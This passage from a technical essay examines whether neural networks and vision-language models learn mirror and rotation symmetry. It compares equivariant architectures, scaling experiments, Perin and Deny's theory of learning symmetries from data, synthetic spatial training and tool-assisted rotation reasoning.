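*Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) keeps these two kinds of value separate through the whole network. A later layer can combine sums with sums and differences with differences, but it can't add a difference to a sum, because the result would neither stay the same nor just change sign when the image is mirrored. This removes half of the possible connections. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs normally needs a million multiplications, while two separate blocks of 500 by 500 need half a million. On ImageNet,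 the larger networks of this kind were about as accurate as ordinary ones or better, with half the computation.

The final layer uses only the values that a flip leaves unchanged, so it gives any picture and its mirror image the same label, even for shapes unlike anything in training. Augmentation cannot guarantee this. But the layer would be useless for left-right questions, because the two images need different answers.

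A left-right question needs an output g that changes sign when the picture is mirrored, so that g(Mx) = −g(x), with positive values meaning "left" and negative values "right". The model would then give opposite answers to the two halves of a flip pair, unless g was exactly zero. Its accuracy on pairs would equal its accuracy on single pictures, and it couldn't have a habit of answering "left". It could still be wrong about both pictures, for instance by confusing the cup with the plate.

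*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) adds quarter turns, which gives eight versions of a square picture: four orientations, each with or without a flip. Its equivariant layers use 12 multiplications to map eight values to eight others, while an ordinary layer uses 64. In a large vision transformer, this reduced total computation by about 40% while matching the ordinary model's accuracy on ImageNet. The total reduction is smaller than the reduction per layer partly because only some of the layers are equivariant. One version drops the symmetry in its later layers and so loses the guarantee.

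Even the full guarantee covers only those eight versions, because a square grid of pixels maps exactly onto itself after a quarter turn but not after a turn of, say, 37 degrees.

### Does the design still pay at large scale?

Some object that equivariant design is unnecessary because a large enough network will learn the symmetry from data. Bökman and colleagues accept that networks often learn approximate equivariance, and argue that engineers might as well build it in and reduce computation. They concede that their equal split between the two kinds of value may not be best, since ordinary classifiers often learn more values that flips leave unchanged.

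Recent ImageNet results support the design, at least for small models. *REViT* (2026) compares a transformer that is equivariant to quarter turns and flips with an ordinary one trained on turned and flipped copies of the images. The equivariant model scored 79.3% with 18 million parameters, and the ordinary one 72.1% with 22 million. An equivariant convolutional network scored 77.4% with 11 million. The gap between the transformers may exaggerate the benefit, because learning every object at several angles could have lowered the ordinary model's accuracy on upright photographs. *REViT-v2* (2026) restricts attention to local windows so that equivariant transformers can handle larger images.

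The most careful test of scale used three-dimensional objects instead of photographs. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of transformer to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. One kind was equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections, and the other was not. When training data were scarce, the equivariant model did much better, but augmentation closed the gap if the ordinary model trained on the same data thousands of times. With plentiful data and equal computation, the equivariant model's error was still about half that of the ordinary model.

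Their fitted curves give errors of 1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary model and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. On these curves, the equivariant model's error is 44% of the ordinary model's at 10¹⁶ operations and 55% at 10¹⁹, the largest budget they tested. At 10²⁵, roughly what the largest language models of 2024 used, it would be 86%. That is a very long extrapolation, and the exponents are uncertain enough that the advantage could also be constant. Brehmer and colleagues add that counting operations overstates the equivariant model's advantage, because its software ran less efficiently.

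Both models preserved shape by construction because they predicted one shift and one rotation for the whole object, then applied these to all its corners. In early trials, this worked substantially better than predicting each corner's position directly. An image generator has no such step, which is one reason it can bend an object while rotating it.

### Can some objects teach the rule for others?

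Equivariant design requires engineers to know the symmetry in advance and express it as an operation on the pixels. Rotating a chair in depth can't be expressed this way, because it reveals surfaces that the original image doesn't show. For such changes, we would like a network trained on views of some objects from every side to generalize to other objects.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained networks on handwritten digits in eight orientations. The training set included nine of the digits in all eight, but left out the upright pose of the tenth, such as the 5. A plain network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new examples of the poses in the training set, but much worse on the missing pose. Training for over 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more angles did, because it made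 the missing pose more like its neighbours.

Their explanation uses a mathematical idealisation. A network with infinitely wide layers predicts the label of a new picture from the labels of its training pictures, weighted by how similar the network's design makes them. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with N poses each. Perin and Deny arrange the 2N pictures in a ring, alternating between the classes, and assume that similarity depends only on the distance around the ring. If one picture is missing from training, the error in its predicted label is

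ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

Each λ is the strength of one wave pattern in the similarities around the ring. λ_N belongs to the fastest pattern, which alternates as the labels do, and ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all the patterns. The network picks the right class if ε is less than 1. This requires a large λ_N, which means the classes are easy to tell apart, and a large ⟨λ⁻¹⟩, which means the poses lie close together.

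With only two poses per class, we can calculate the result by hand. Let p be the similarity between pictures of different classes and q the similarity between the two poses of one class, where 1 means identical. The λ values are 1 + 2p + q, 1 − q (twice) and 1 − 2p + q. The correct prediction in the table is +1.

| | p | q | Error ε | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses look alike, classes differ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | +0.54 |
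| Poses look less alike than the classes do | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| The design treats the poses as identical | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The second row describes a realistic danger, since an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The formula contains no term for a rule learned from other classes. When Perin and Deny extended the theory to all ten digits, it still only combined comparisons between pairs of classes, yet it roughly reproduced the accuracy of a real network. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of angles, without a sudden jump that would suggest the network had found the rule.

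The third row shows why built-in invariance succeeds. When Perin and Deny gave a convolutional network a final layer that averages over all positions, it generalised perfectly to digits in positions missing from training. But every layer has to preserve the symmetry. Biscione and Bowers found that adding such a layer to VGG16 gave it 98% accuracy across the canvas without earlier training on shifted pictures, but ResNet-50, which already has one, did not generalise this way. Its errors formed a checkerboard pattern, which suggests that subsampling caused them.

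Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their designers did not build in. This is too strong as a claim about all training, and their theory is better evidence that labels alone are a poor way to teach a symmetry. Biscione and Bowers' networks learned a tolerance to shifts that carried over to new kinds of object, although convolution gave them a head start. The theory also assumes a fixed measure of similarity, whereas real networks can change theirs as they learn. Perin and Deny acknowledge this, and mention other methods that train a network on pairs of pictures showing the same object before and after a transformation. Networks trained with some of these methods have partly generalized 3D rotations to new classes of object.

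### Synthetic scenes and intermediate images

For VLMs, a common remedy is extra training on spatial questions that a program generates from known geometry. The program can compute exact answers and produce as many mirrored pairs and unusual angles as developers want. The results so far are uneven. Extra spatial training raised SpatialLadder's CV-Bench score by 8 points, but fine-tuning on MirrorQA helped only a few models, and fine-tuning on rotated photographs did not teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to distinguish clockwise from counterclockwise quarter turns.

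Another approach lets the model draw a picture as part of its reasoning. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models that can produce both text and images, in two stages. In the first stage, the model receives an altered picture without any instruction, describes it, generates the restored picture and describes the result. The 270,896 examples cover seven kinds of alteration, one of which is rotation or flipping. The second stage adds 180,490 examples with questions, including some about rotated objects and other viewpoints. Where possible, the answers come from geometry or existing annotations.

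The rotation and flip exercises probably teach different things. A model can usually tell that a photograph lies on its side, because the sky or the floor is in the wrong place. But a flipped photograph without lettering often looks normal, so the model can restore it only by using cues like those in *Visual Chirality*, such as which side a shirt's buttons are on. The flip exercise may therefore reward knowledge of these details more than knowledge of reflection.

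Without the training, generating pictures did not help. On 500 spatial questions, BAGEL, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 47.4% when it reasoned in text and 41.2% when it had to draw a picture first. Replacing its picture with a correct one raised the score only to 42.0%. So on these questions, the model's main problem was using the picture rather than drawing it.

After both stages, BAGEL's accuracy rose by an average of 11.3 points across twelve benchmarks. With the same amount of second-stage training, adding the first stage raised accuracy by 6.5 points on three of them. Gu and colleagues take the gains on nine benchmarks unrelated to the second-stage tasks as evidence that the skills generalise. However, the comparison favours the trained model, because they measured the gains against BAGEL reasoning in text, which often reached its length limit before answering the hardest questions.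 The table also includes BAGEL's scores when it answered directly.

| | Direct answer | Reasoning in text | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube (related to training) | 34.7% | 29.7% | 60.4% |
| MMSI (related to training) | 31.6% | 27.4% | 34.4% |
| OmniSpatial (unrelated) | 45.8% | 31.6% | 45.3% |
| SpatialViz (unrelated) | 33.6% | 13.0% | 33.2% |

These four benchmarks require a model to infer what the picture doesn't show, such as another viewpoint. Compared with direct answers, the trained model improved greatly on MindCube, slightly on MMSI, and not at all on the two unrelated benchmarks, with an average gain of about 9 points across all twelve benchmarks. The training clearly improved some visual skills, but these scores are weak evidence that it taught a general ability to imagine rotations.

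### Letting the model use a tool

A VLM that can run image software can use it to rotate the picture instead of having to work out how the picture would look rotated, which probably explains why o3 did so well on rotated letters when it had such tools. Cropping helps by enlarging small objects that the model has trouble seeing. But a crop that shows only a cup doesn't show which side of the plate the cup is on.

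Code can also compare two shapes for the model. To decide whether one flat shape is a rotated copy or a mirror image of another, a program can turn the second shape in steps of 5 degrees, count the matching pixels at each step, then flip the shape and repeat. That takes 144 comparisons, and the best match gives the answer. The program could instead take three matching corners from each shape and compare the signs of the signed areas of the triangles they form. Both methods work for unfamiliar shapes and at any angle, though the step size limits the precision of the first.

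The model still has to give the program the right input. If it swaps two corners of one shape, the sign of the area reverses, and the calculation, though exact, reports a mirror image when the shape was only rotated. A model that made this mistake one time in ten would score 90%. If it matched corners equally well at every angle, its accuracy would not fall for larger turns, whereas the accuracy of a model that had only learned familiar views would. With photographs of solid objects, the software also has to estimate the shape of the hidden sides.

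Whether such a system has the rule depends on whether we count the software as part of it. Together, the model and its software can have a procedure that works for any flat shape and any angle, which is what a rule means here. Without the software, the model may have no such procedure and could fall back to guessing. A person who compares shapes with tracing paper may depend on the paper in the same way, but we wouldn't say they don't understand rotation. They know that rotating the paper keeps the shape the same and that flipping it over gives the mirror image.

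It also matters who wrote the procedure. When developers supply a function that compares handedness, the model only has to call it at the right time. A program the model writes itself is better evidence that it has learned the rule than a correct explanation in words, because the program applies the rule to produce the answer. The model could still copy standard code from its training data, so a good test would use a task without a ready-made function, such as reflecting a pattern on a grid of hexagons.
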